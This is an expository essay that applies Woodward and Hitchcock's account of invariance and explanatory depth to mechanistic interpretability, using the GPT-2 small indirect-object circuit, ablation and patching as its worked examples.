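# Invariance, Stability and Explanatory Depth of Neural Network Mechanisms

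## Circuits, interventions and what-if questions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs by analysing its internal computation. Researchers in the field typically look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly. Researchers offer circuits as explanations. The philosophers of science James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock hold that an explanation rests on a generalization that still holds when someone intervenes on the variables it mentions. Such a generalization can be used to answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions, or what-if questions for short, which ask what the outcome would have been if some variable had taken another value. This standard suits neural networks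 unusually well because anyone who has the weights can change an internal value and rerun the computation.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a score called a logit for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Each token position has its own vector of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. The parts of each layer then take turns reading from it and adding their outputs to it.

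Those parts are mainly attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches, the more the head "attends" to that key's position, meaning it copies more of the information there (the value vector). MLP blocks work on one position at a time, transforming what the stream holds there. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

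Heads and MLP blocks communicate through the residual stream, so we can draw the network as a graph. The nodes are components, meaning parts treated as units, and an edge connects two components when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. A circuit is a piece of this graph, but definitions differ on how much of the model's behaviour it must reproduce. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires a circuit to fully recreate the model's input-output behaviour on its own. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) require only a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on the task, which is closer to what published circuits achieve.

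### Intervening on one prompt

The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, while "John", the subject, is a plausible wrong answer. They measured performance by the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Over 100,000 such prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the indirect object being about 35 times as probable as the subject. The model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

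Suppose a researcher suspects that head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) supplies the name. The crudest check is ablation, in which the researcher runs the prompt, overwrites the head's output to remove its information, lets the later layers compute as usual, and measures the new logit difference. Zeros are the simplest replacement, but they are arbitrary, and later components may depend on the head's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts kept the same sentence templates but used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The average keeps what is constant across these prompts, such as the fact that the head outputs a name, and removes what varies, such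 as which name it outputs. Averaging over the original prompts would have kept too much information, because all of them repeat a name and the average would preserve that fact.

Activation patching is more selective. Makou and colleagues describe a method with three runs. The first is a clean run on the original prompt, with all activations saved. The second is a corrupt run on a modified prompt that lacks the crucial information, such as the Anna, Tom and Peter sentence. The third repeats one of these runs but replaces a single component's activation with its value from the other. Putting a corrupt value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting a clean value into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Wang and colleagues introduced a refinement called path patching, which limits the swap to chosen routes through the network,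 such as the one from head 9.9 straight to the logits, and holds the other heads at their original values. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an interchange intervention as running a model on a base input while fixing some internal variables to the values they would take on a different, source input. The researcher also writes down a simple algorithm that the network supposedly implements, makes the matching change there to predict the network's output, and checks whether the two outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which they agree. For the example prompt, the source might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which swaps the first two names. If certain heads encode the position where the repeated name first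 occurred, then their output copied from the source run should point to Mary's position in the base prompt, and the model should shift towards "John".

All these operations have the same formal structure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a network as a chain of structural equations, one for each stage of the computation, and treats both zeroing and patching as changes to those equations. The network contains no randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine the output. A what-if question about a single prompt therefore has one answer, which can be found by running the model once more. Economists and biologists can rarely answer such questions this directly.

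### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. Using path patching, they found that only a few late heads affected the answer directly. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on back towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Reported job on the example prompt |
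|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | copy information about "John" to the token after the first "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 4 | produce the same kind of signal with help from the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | at the last token, pick up that signal and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | at the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
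| Negative Name Mover | 2 | push against the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | take over the copying if the Name Movers are ablated |

The heads outside the last two classes carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

The evidence for the individual roles is strongest for the Name Movers. They put an average attention probability of 0.59 on the indirect object, and when Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for the Duplicate Token and Induction heads is weaker, and Wang and colleagues list checks on both that they skipped for lack of time. They also left the MLP blocks intact. Ablating all the MLP blocks after the first makes the model unable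 to do the task, so the 26 heads produce the behaviour only with most of the rest of the model in place.

The usual measure of a circuit as a whole is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit run alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit with every head outside it mean-ablated. Wang and colleagues found that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, which is 13% of $F(M) = 3.56$, and so reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

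That number is a weak test of whether a circuit is complete, since a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers had a gap of only 0.1. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The two did when the heads were chosen at random or a whole class at a time. But when a search procedure chose heads to make them diverge, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect. By this measure, the circuit leaves out things that the model uses.

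The indirect-object circuit is an early result with known gaps, and later researchers have tested it rigorously. Some have reported that it fails on ordinary-looking prompts, and others that different prompts yield different circuits for the same task. It is still a common test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task partly because it could compare its results with existing mechanistic work. The circuit is a good example here because so much is known about where the account holds and where it fails.

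### The minimal condition for an explanation

For much of the twentieth century, the leading theory of scientific explanation was Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model. According to this model, we explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature together with the circumstances. Woodward recounts a well-known counterexample in the survey chapter *Explanation*. All males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a male who regularly takes them, so Jones fails to get pregnant. The deduction is valid and its premises are true, but the pills don't explain the outcome because it doesn't depend on them. Jones would not have become pregnant without them either.

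Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, put counterfactual dependence in the place that Hempel had given to laws. In the companion paper, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give an explanation this standard form:

$$X_1 = x_1, \ldots, X_n = x_n$$
$$Y = g(X_1, \ldots, X_n)$$
$$\text{so } Y = y = g(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

The first line gives the actual values of the explaining variables, the second is the generalization, and the third is the outcome to be explained. The values must be at least approximately true of the system. The generalization must be invariant under testing interventions, meaning that for at least one change to the $X$s, it predicts an outcome that differs from the actual one and that would occur if the change were made.

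"Intervention" has a strict sense here. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, requires that an intervention on $X$ be entirely responsible for the change in $X$, that it affect $Y$ only through $X$, and that it not be correlated with other causes of $Y$. In his example, a barometer's reading correlates with storms because air pressure causes both. If someone nails the dial to a randomly chosen reading, the correlation disappears, so the reading does not explain the storm.

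It is also not enough for a generalization to survive changes in things it doesn't mention. Woodward's example is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes", which would hold wherever Mars was that day. But putting a penny in that pocket would not turn it into a dime, so the generalization fails under changes to a variable it does mention, whether a coin is in the pocket.

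The condition is nevertheless modest. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate it with a plant whose height $Y$ depends on the water $X_1$ and the fertilizer $X_2$ it receives:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

where $U$ stands for unknown sources of error. Nobody would call this a law of nature. Other plants of the same kind may not obey it, and there may even be plants that get the same water and fertilizer and grow to a different height. But suppose $a_1$ is 2 centimetres per litre, and another litre really would have made this plant about 2 centimetres taller. Then the equation correctly describes what the plant's height depends on, and by this standard it explains the height, though not deeply.

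### The circuit claim in the same form

A list of 26 heads does not yet have this form, because it contains no $g$. An experiment in an appendix to *Interpretability in the Wild* comes close to supplying one. Wang and colleagues concluded that the S-Inhibition heads send two signals to the Name Movers: one about where the repeated name first occurred, the other about which name it is. Let $S_{pos}$ be 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it is inverted. Let $S_{tok}$ be 1 when the name signal is the original one, 0 when it comes from an unrelated name and −1 when it is inverted. They built prompts for each of the six combinations, patched the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from those prompts into the original runs, and summarized the results as

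$$Y \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

where $Y$ is the average logit difference. The two signals play the part of water and fertilizer. The heads come in as the machinery: the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads hold the $X$s, and the Name Movers, with everything else downstream, carry out $g$.

| $S_{pos}$ | $S_{tok}$ | Equation gives | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.30 | 3.55 |
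| 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| −1 | 0 | −2.31 | −1.96 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.30 | −3.16 |

The first row is the actual case. Each of the other five is a testing intervention, because the equation predicts an outcome different from the actual one, and each measured value is close to the prediction. The fourth row is the swapped-names example from earlier. With only the position signal inverted, the model's output does shift to favor "John". On this evidence, the claim meets the minimum requirement.

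Wang and colleagues chose the two coefficients after seeing the six measurements, so the table shows a good fit, which is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Every measured value is also higher than the equation's, by 0.28 on average, so the equation is missing a constant term. The numbers are averages over many prompts and may not hold for any particular one. Each patch also replaced the entire output of four heads. If that output carries anything besides the two signals that affects the answer, the patch also changed $Y$ by another route and was not strictly an intervention on the two signals. Wang and colleagues concede that they do not fully know what the signals are.

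The faithfulness score, by contrast, does not help to meet the minimal condition. Geiger and colleagues formalize the search for a circuit as a claim with three variables: the input, a switch for whether the connections outside the circuit have been cut, and the output. The claim is that flipping the switch does not change the output. For any prompt, then, the predicted output is the same with or without the ablation, so the ablation is not a testing intervention. A faithfulness of 87% is evidence that the rest of the network matters little to the task, but it does not show what the answer depends on inside the circuit.

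The minimum is also easy to meet. The rule "GPT-2 small outputs the name that occurs only once" meets it without mentioning any internal part. If we change the second "John" in the example to "Mary", the rule correctly predicts that the answer will change to "John". That is a successful testing intervention, and it required no interpretability research. At the other extreme, as Geiger and colleagues point out, the weights already give every low-level causal fact about a model, but in a form that no human can follow. A circuit account has to explain more than the rule does while being easier to understand than the weights.

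Generalizations that meet Hitchcock and Woodward's minimum condition can still be more or less invariant, and the explanations built on them deeper or shallower. The equation for the two signals comes from one model and from prompts built with 15 sentence templates, with the first two names in either order, 100 English first names, and a short list of places and objects. It may describe how GPT-2 small finds indirect objects in general, or it may be prompt-bound, holding only on the kind of prompt on which researchers found the circuit. It is still an open question how much more than one successful testing intervention an account of this or any other circuit needs before it counts as deep.

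## Depth as range of invariance

Hitchcock and Woodward say an explanation that meets the minimum condition is deeper when its generalization can be used to answer more what-if questions about the system. They regard this as equivalent to the generalization having a wider range of invariance, which is the set of interventions under which it holds.

Woodward illustrates the idea with a 1944 example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. Suppose someone measures how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal, always on a flat, dry road. The formula might be very accurate and useful for driving, but a hill, a headwind, a different fuel mixture or clean spark plugs would make it inaccurate. Woodward holds that the formula explains the car's speed, but only shallowly. An explanation based on the principles of thermodynamics and engineering that govern the engine is deeper, because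 those principles would hold through all of these changes.

Hitchcock and Woodward explain what "more invariant" means by comparing two generalizations, $G$ and $G'$, that purport to explain the same outcome. $G$ includes a variable $X$ and holds under interventions that set $X$ to any value in a range $R$. They list seven ways in which $G'$ can improve on $G$, with examples about falling bodies, gases and plants. After each of the seven, this report adds its own translation to circuits. Most of these translations use Wang and colleagues' two-signal equation, $Y \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$.

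### Accuracy, width and overlap

$G'$ may simply be more accurate than $G$ over the same range. Galileo's law of free fall is $h = 4.9t^2$, where $h$ is the height of the drop in metres and $t$ the time in seconds. The strength of gravity varies a little from place to place, so a local measurement gives a better constant than 4.9. Adding the missing constant of 0.28 to the equation for the two signals similarly reduces its average error to 0.10 and its largest error from 0.45 to 0.17. The amended equation can be used to answer the same what-if questions more accurately. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that it might be natural to call this an improvement in accuracy, a virtue distinct from depth.

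$G'$ may also hold over a range that contains $R$ and extends beyond it. Newton's laws of motion hold under interventions on a body's velocity that keep it far below the speed of light. Special relativity is slightly more accurate in that range and also holds at high speeds. In a circuit, researchers could multiply the position signal by a number $k$ before the Name Mover heads read it. An account that predicts $Y$ correctly for every $k$ between −2 and 2 is deeper than one that does so only for $k$ between 0 and 1.

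It is less clear which account is deeper when the two ranges overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose one circuit account is right for $k$ from 0 to 1 and another for $k$ from 0.5 to 2. In the unmodified model $k$ is 1, so the first account fails for any increase in the signal, while the second holds for some changes in both directions. Hitchcock and Woodward say it may be reasonable to prefer a generalization if the actual value falls more squarely within its range, or if it is more accurate where both hold. Their caution seems right, because the first account can still be used to answer questions about a very weak signal, with $k$ below 0.5, where the second fails.

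### Ranges with gaps

Their next comparison concerns a deliberately silly law. Nelson Goodman was a philosopher known for inventing artificial predicates that fit all the observations so far, and Hitchcock and Woodward "Goodmanize" Galileo's law as follows:

$$h + (h-h_0)(h-h_1)\cdots(h-h_n) = at^2$$

The long product is zero at each of the heights $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_n$, so the equation agrees with Galileo's there. With just two such heights, 20 and 45 metres, and $a = 4.9$, the equation correctly implies that raising the drop from the first to the second would lengthen the fall from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds, so it passes a testing intervention. But for a drop of 19 metres it gives 3.0 seconds instead of 2.0, and for 21 metres the left side is negative, so it gives no fall time. Adding more factors makes the equation true at more heights.

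Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that this law does not explain the fall even shallowly. They compare it to a broken watch that tells the right time twice a day. To exclude such cases, they suggest requiring a generalization to hold under all testing interventions within some neighbourhood of the actual values, which is much stricter than requiring it to hold under one.

The corresponding circuit account would make correct predictions for the sentence about Mary, John and the store and for a few scattered others, but fail on sentences that differ from these by a single name or place. A researcher could arrive at such an account by accident, by searching through subsets of heads until one fit a fixed list of prompts. The repair is harder to apply to prompts than to heights, because prompts have no natural distance between them. Someone has to decide whether a prompt's neighbours are the same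 sentence with other names, a paraphrase, or a longer sentence with the same structure. The repair is easier to apply to internal signals, because researchers can change them by small amounts. But the evidence for the two-signal equation consists of six isolated points, which do not show whether it holds when the position signal is at 90% of its usual strength.

### How a variable is set

Whether a generalization holds may depend on how $X$ gets its value as well as on the value itself. Hitchcock and Woodward return to the plant whose height depends on its total water and fertilizer. The equation fails if a gardener delivers the water with a high-pressure hose that damages the plant. One can say that the hosing was not an intervention on the amount of water, since it affected the height by another route. The equation also fails if the gardener pours the whole season's water on the plant on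 the last day, but then it is more natural to say that the gardener did intervene on the total and that "total water" is too coarse a variable. They add that the boundary between the two diagnoses is fuzzy and matters little, because in both cases a better generalization would be less sensitive to the method of watering. One could replace the total with a separate variable for each week of the season.

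Circuit researchers must choose how to remove a component's information. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) distinguishes zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling, which replaces the component's activations with those from another prompt. Other things equal, an account is deeper if its predictions hold under all three than if they hold only under mean ablation.

Both of Hitchcock and Woodward's diagnoses apply to the noisy results that Wang and colleagues got when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros. Zeroing a head may remove both the name and a constant that later layers rely on, much as the hose breaks stems while delivering water. Alternatively, "whether the head is working" is too coarse a variable, because a head can stop working in several ways that have different effects downstream. The two-signal equation is a step towards a finer account because it describes what the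 heads transmit, while a plain ablation result shows only whether they transmit anything.

### Turning background conditions into variables

The last two comparisons belong together. $G'$ may be less sensitive than $G$ to background conditions, which are factors that neither generalization mentions but that may affect whether either holds. Hitchcock and Woodward admit that it seems odd at first to count this as greater explanatory depth. The claim about the coins in Clinton's pocket holds under countless changes in its background, yet it explains nothing.

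They answer that a generalization is sensitive to its background because it omits a variable on which the outcome depends. A generalization holds across many backgrounds because it already includes many of the relevant variables. Lower sensitivity therefore results from the difference described in their seventh comparison, in which $G'$ includes an explicit variable for something that $G$ treated as background.

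Galileo's law and Newton's laws are the main example. Newton's second law and law of gravitation together imply that for short drops, ignoring air resistance,

$$h = \frac{GM}{2R^2}\,t^2$$

where $M$ and $R$ are the mass and radius of the planet and $G$ is the gravitational constant. Galileo's 4.9 is the value of $GM/2R^2$ on the Earth's surface. According to *Mars Fact Sheet*, Mars has 0.107 times the Earth's mass and 0.532 times its radius. Dividing 0.107 by $0.532^2$ shows that gravity there is about 0.38 times as strong, or 3.71 m/s² against 9.80. For longer drops gravity changes noticeably on the way down and the formula needs an integral, but it follows from the same two laws.

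| Drop | Galileo's law | Newton's laws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m on Earth | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 20 m on Mars | 2.0 s (wrong) | 3.3 s |
| 6,378 km (one Earth radius) above the Earth's surface | 19 min (wrong) | 35 min |

Galileo's law explains why a stone dropped from 20 metres on Earth takes two seconds to land. We can also use it to work out how long the stone would have taken from 10 metres or 30, but not how long it would have taken if the Earth had been as small and light as Mars. Newton's laws cover that case too. They also explain why Galileo's law holds where it does, and what would make it false.

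Hitchcock and Woodward call this "perhaps, the most fundamental way" for one generalization to provide a deeper explanation than another. In their view, explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on, so a generalization that makes one more dependence explicit explains more. In the other comparisons, the deeper generalization gives better answers about variables already included, while here it adds a new one. They give a second example from population genetics. The Hardy-Weinberg law predicts how common each genotype will be from how common each gene was a generation earlier, but only if there is no migration, mutation, selection and so on. More complex equations include migration, mutation and fitness as variables, so they predict what happens when those conditions fail.

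According to a footnote, restricting a generalization protects it from counterexamples without making it deeper. If Galileo's law were restricted to falls "on a body with the mass and radius of the Earth", Mars would not be an exception to the law, but we still couldn't use it to calculate how long things take to fall there.

This is probably the most useful of the seven for circuits. Like Galileo's 4.9, the coefficients 2.31 and 0.99 are constants that presumably depend on things the equation does not mention, such as the sentence template, the distance between the names, or how common the names are. If the coefficients change on longer sentences, a researcher can restrict the claim to the 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used. That is honest, like adding "on Earth" to Galileo's law, but a deeper account would include sentence length as a variable and predict the new coefficients.

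The list of heads may also depend on the background. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with others that have the same meaning can yield a substantially different circuit. The resulting circuits may all make correct predictions, because a network could have several routes to one output. But the finding suggests that the choice of examples is one of the background conditions, and that a deeper account would explain which feature of the examples changes the circuit.

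### Why scope does not count

Hitchcock and Woodward distinguish a generalization's range of invariance, which concerns changes to the system under study, from its scope, which is the number and variety of systems to which it applies. Newton's laws apply to more objects than Galileo's law does, but in their view this wider scope is not what makes Newton's laws deeper.

One of their arguments uses an artificial law made by joining Galileo's law to the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The joint law has wider scope than either part because it makes predictions about both stones and gases. But someone who wants to know why a stone took three seconds to fall learns no more from it than from Galileo's law. No change in the pressure of a gas would have altered the fall, and no intervention on any variable in the joint law would make Galileo's law false.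 An intervention on the Earth's mass would make it false, which is why Newton's laws, unlike the joint law, explain Galileo's law.

Hitchcock and Woodward also imagine two circuits of biological neurons. N1 occurs in animals as different as snails and humans, and the same generalizations describe it in all of them. N2 occurs in a single species of snail. The generalizations about N1 have much greater scope, but both sets could hold under exactly the same interventions on the neurons. In that case, they say, the explanation of what N1 does in a given animal is no deeper than the explanation of what N2 does in the snail.

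That seems right, but wide scope may still be evidence of a wide range of invariance. Snails and humans differ in body temperature, size and the rest of the nervous system, so a generalization that holds in both probably holds across many differences that would count as background changes for either one. A similar question about scope and range arises when a circuit appears in retrained copies of a model.

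Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman 2022) applies Hitchcock and Woodward's account to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque systems understandable. Buijsman counts an explanation as better if it covers more algorithms. For example, an image classifier recognizes a fish called a tench by the fingers of the person holding it, because fingers were strongly correlated with tench in the training data and relying on them was therefore the easiest way to improve accuracy. Buijsman points out that the same explanation fits a hiring system that rejects women who apply for engineering jobs, and argues that this breadth makes the explanation deeper.

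By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, covering the hiring system adds only scope. Buijsman's better argument is that we can also use the explanation to work out how this classifier would behave if its training set had included images of tench without fingers. Answering that question adds depth because it concerns the original system, or at least the system the same training process would have produced. The explanation would be just as deep if no hiring system had ever made the same mistake. Buijsman concedes that covering more algorithms may not always help, and leaves open how to define which ones are relevant.

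### Unification and causal history

Two older theories suggest other measures of depth. Philip Kitcher held that science explains by unifying, which means deriving many facts from a few assumptions by reusing the same patterns of argument. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) includes unification among the virtues scored in its rubric for judging explanations in interpretability.

Hitchcock and Woodward's first objection is that judging depth by unification favors generalizations with wide scope, even ones that are not invariant. Their example is the generalization that the microwave radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of 3 kelvin in every region of the universe. One could use it in any number of derivations, but it is not clear that any testing intervention on it is well defined, and a slight difference in the early universe would have made it false.

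Their other objection is that Kitcher apparently cannot both rule out non-explanations and allow degrees of depth. He denies that birth control pills explain why John Jones is not pregnant, on the ground that a set of explanations that appeals to Jones's sex is more unified. This works only if a less unified explanation is no explanation at all. But then Galileo's law, which is less unified than Newton's, explains nothing either, and neither does anything else except the most unified theory. If less unified explanations are merely shallower, Galileo's law still explains something, but the pills become a shallow explanation of why Jones is not pregnant. An account based on invariance can do both, because the generalization about the pills fails under every testing intervention, while Galileo's law holds under some.

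The dilemma works against Kitcher's own version. Someone could avoid it by using testing interventions to decide whether something explains and unification to decide how deeply it explains. This mixed view would still have to rank N1 above N2, so the objection is only as damaging as the intuition that they are equal is strong.

David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. This suggests that a deeper explanation gives more of that history. Hitchcock and Woodward picture the event as a point at the top of a page, with lines of causes running up to it. One can add information vertically, by saying why the plant got so much water or which growth processes the water set off. They don't object to this, and say that their own explanations can be linked to form a longer history. But they object that Lewis leaves out the horizontal dimension, which is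 how finely an explanation describes the dependence at any one step.

On Lewis's original theory, $c$ causes $e$ roughly when $e$ would not have occurred without $c$. A causal claim of this kind answers a single what-if question. For example, if the charge on a wire causes an electric field of a certain strength nearby, then that particular field would not have existed without that particular charge, whereas Coulomb's law gives the field's strength for any charge. Lewis later revised the theory so that causes "influence" their effects, meaning that a range of alterations in $c$ leads to a range of alterations in $e$. Hitchcock and Woodward say this comes very close to invariance, and that Lewis could have adopted most of their account of depth. They suspect he would have declined, because he had argued earlier that general laws are not themselves part of the information an explanation gives.

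Much circuit research is vertical in this sense. Wang and colleagues' seven classes of heads give a long causal history of the answer. Ablating a head shows only what would happen without it. Adding an eighth class would lengthen the history without showing any more about how the answer depends on the other seven. The two-signal equation covers only a short part of that history, but it describes that part in more detail than an ablation could.

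### What the account can rank

Hitchcock and Woodward acknowledge that their seven comparisons can conflict. A deeper theory of plant growth would include many more variables than water and fertilizer, yet might predict the height of an actual plant less accurately than the simple equation. They see the same pattern in economics, where older work describing particular institutions was often accurate but shallow, while the modern theory of industrial organization explains more but leaves out the details of individual firms. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that this happens even in physics, since applying a fundamental law to a real system always requires idealizations and approximations. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that depth "is not one-dimensional", but they give no rule for weighing its dimensions against each other. If one circuit account predicts logit differences to within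 0.1 on 15 templates, and another predicts them to within 0.5 on any English sentence with two names, their criteria don't determine which is deeper overall.

*Invariance and Explanatory Depth* argues that counting interventions cannot settle such cases. If moving a gear stick by hand puts a car into third gear, then so do infinitely many slightly different movements of the hand. Any generalization that holds under one intervention therefore holds under infinitely many, so by this count all explanations are equally deep.

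A digital network is an exception in principle, because its prompts and stored numbers are finite in number, but the count would still be useless. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than $10^{65}$ prompts of 14 tokens, the length of the sentence about Mary and John. Nearly all are gibberish, so a count would mostly measure how well an account works on gibberish.

Woodward relies on inclusion instead. One generalization is more invariant than another if it holds under every change that the other does and under some that the other does not. This works for infinite sets of changes as well as finite ones. For example, the van der Waals equation extends the ideal gas law with terms for the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them. It holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and also in dense gases where that law fails. But as Woodward acknowledges, inclusion "yields only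 a partial ordering", because for many pairs of generalizations neither range contains the other.

Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, gives a clean example of such a pair. Kepler's law of areas says that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. One explanation uses the planet's angular momentum $\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{p}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is its position relative to the sun and $\mathbf{p}$ its momentum. The magnitude of $\mathbf{L}$ is $2m$ times the rate at which the line sweeps out area, with $m$ the planet's mass. Newton's second law gives

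$$\frac{d\mathbf{L}}{dt} = \mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{F}$$

and because the sun's pull $\mathbf{F}$ points along $\mathbf{r}$, the right side is zero and the rate never changes. The other explanation, which goes back to a geometrical proof of Newton's, uses only the fact that the force changes the planet's momentum along the line to the sun. It doesn't matter by how much.

The angular momentum explanation can be used to work out how the rate at which the planet sweeps out area would change if a sideways force acted on it, and the geometrical explanation cannot. But the geometrical explanation shows that the law of areas would still hold if the amount of acceleration a force produces did not follow Newton's second law. Neither range contains the other, so the account does not rank them. Imbert objects that the geometrical explanation is better because it leaves out what is irrelevant to the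 law of areas, and proposed one of several later measures of depth in response.

Circuit research also produces unranked pairs of accounts. The rule "GPT-2 small outputs the name that occurs only once" predicts what happens when someone changes the names in the prompt, even to names that Wang and colleagues never used, but it does not predict what happens when someone patches the S-Inhibition heads. The two-signal equation predicts the results of patching but does not by itself predict which signals a new prompt would produce. An account that joined them by stating how the names in a prompt set the two signals and how the signals set the output would rank above both. Unlike the law about stones and gases, it would combine variables that all affect the same outcome.

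When neither of two generalizations' ranges of invariance includes the other, Woodward compares them by importance. Scientists in each field treat some changes as especially important and value generalizations that hold under them. Physicists expect fundamental laws to hold when a system moves to another place or time, turns in space, or travels at a different constant velocity. They base these expectations on long experience of which relationships turned out to be invariant, and under what changes. Interpretability researchers have little such experience so far. They can decide that paraphrases matter more than random strings of tokens, and most people would agree, but they base that decision on what they want the model for, not on past discoveries about circuits.

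The account also sets no threshold for calling an explanation "deep". Above the minimum condition, it only supports comparisons, so the claim that one explanation of a circuit is deeper than another can be true or false when both address the same outcome and one range contains the other. Calling a single explanation "deep" has no definite meaning until someone names a rival explanation or lists the what-if questions that a deep explanation would have to answer.

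## Other measures of explanatory depth

Hitchcock and Woodward's account leaves many pairs of explanations unranked, because each may hold under changes where the other fails. Other philosophers have proposed measures that would rank some of these pairs, but the measures often give conflicting rankings. Two accounts of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the store show where the rankings conflict.

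Accounts A and B are hypothetical, as are their accuracy figures. Account A names the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found. For prompts built from one sentence template, it predicts the average logit difference to within 0.1, both in the intact model and with any one of those heads ablated. Account B states only the three-step algorithm for finding the name that occurs once. It correctly predicts which of the two names the model will rank higher for 90% of the prompts from each of 50 templates, including A's.

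Hitchcock and Woodward's criteria do not rank A against B. We can use A to work out what the model would do without head 9.9, which B leaves out, but we need B to work out what it would do with a different template, because A fails there. The philosophers below did not have circuits in mind, so applying their measures to A and B takes some interpretation.

### Stability and specificity

In later work Woodward treats stability as a virtue separate from invariance under interventions. A generalization is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change, especially in ways we regard as important. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, illustrate this with one of Woodward's examples. Suppose that a certain gene makes people take risks, and that someone with the gene went bungee-jumping. The claim that the gene causes bungee-jumping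 holds only for people who can afford to jump and live near a place to do it, while the claim that the gene causes risk-taking holds wherever any risky activity is available. The second claim is therefore more stable, and it also seems to explain more.

The sentence template is a background condition for both A and B, because neither includes it as a variable. B holds on A's template and on 49 others, so B is more stable if being right 90% of the time counts as holding.

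Two effects can have the same average strength but differ in stability. For example, ablating one head might lower the logit difference by 1 on every template, while ablating another lowers it by 2 on half the templates and has no effect on the rest. Both lower it by 1 on average, but only the first head's effect is stable. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Vasilyeva and others as evidence that people favor the more stable relationship in cases like this. Evidence about what people find explanatory gives some support for counting stability as a virtue, but it doesn't settle whether they are right.

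Woodward uses "specificity" for two further features of causal relationships. One is fine-grained control, in which many different values of the cause lead to many different values of the effect. A radio's tuning dial gives this kind of control over what you hear, while its on-off switch does not. The other is having few side effects. Smoking is unspecific in this sense because it has many bad effects besides lung cancer. Woodward claims that stable or specific relationships have advantages for someone who wants to control an outcome, but not that they are always more important.

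B ranks higher on fine-grained control, even though it leaves out all the model's internal mechanisms. It cites the names in the prompt as the cause, and changing them can lead the model to output any of a hundred different names. A covers only what happens when a head is present or absent. We can't rank the two on side effects without testing what else the heads and the names affect.

### Breadth and guidance

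Blanchard and colleagues argue that "stability" covers two virtues, breadth and guidance. A generalization is broader than another if it holds in every background circumstance where the other does and in some where the other fails. For example, the claim about risk-taking is broader than the claim about bungee-jumping. A generalization is more guiding than another if it makes explicit a condition that the other needs but leaves out. For example, only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease, so "high levels of cholesterol cause heart disease" holds only when the cholesterol is low-density. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" holds in exactly the same cases but makes that condition explicit.

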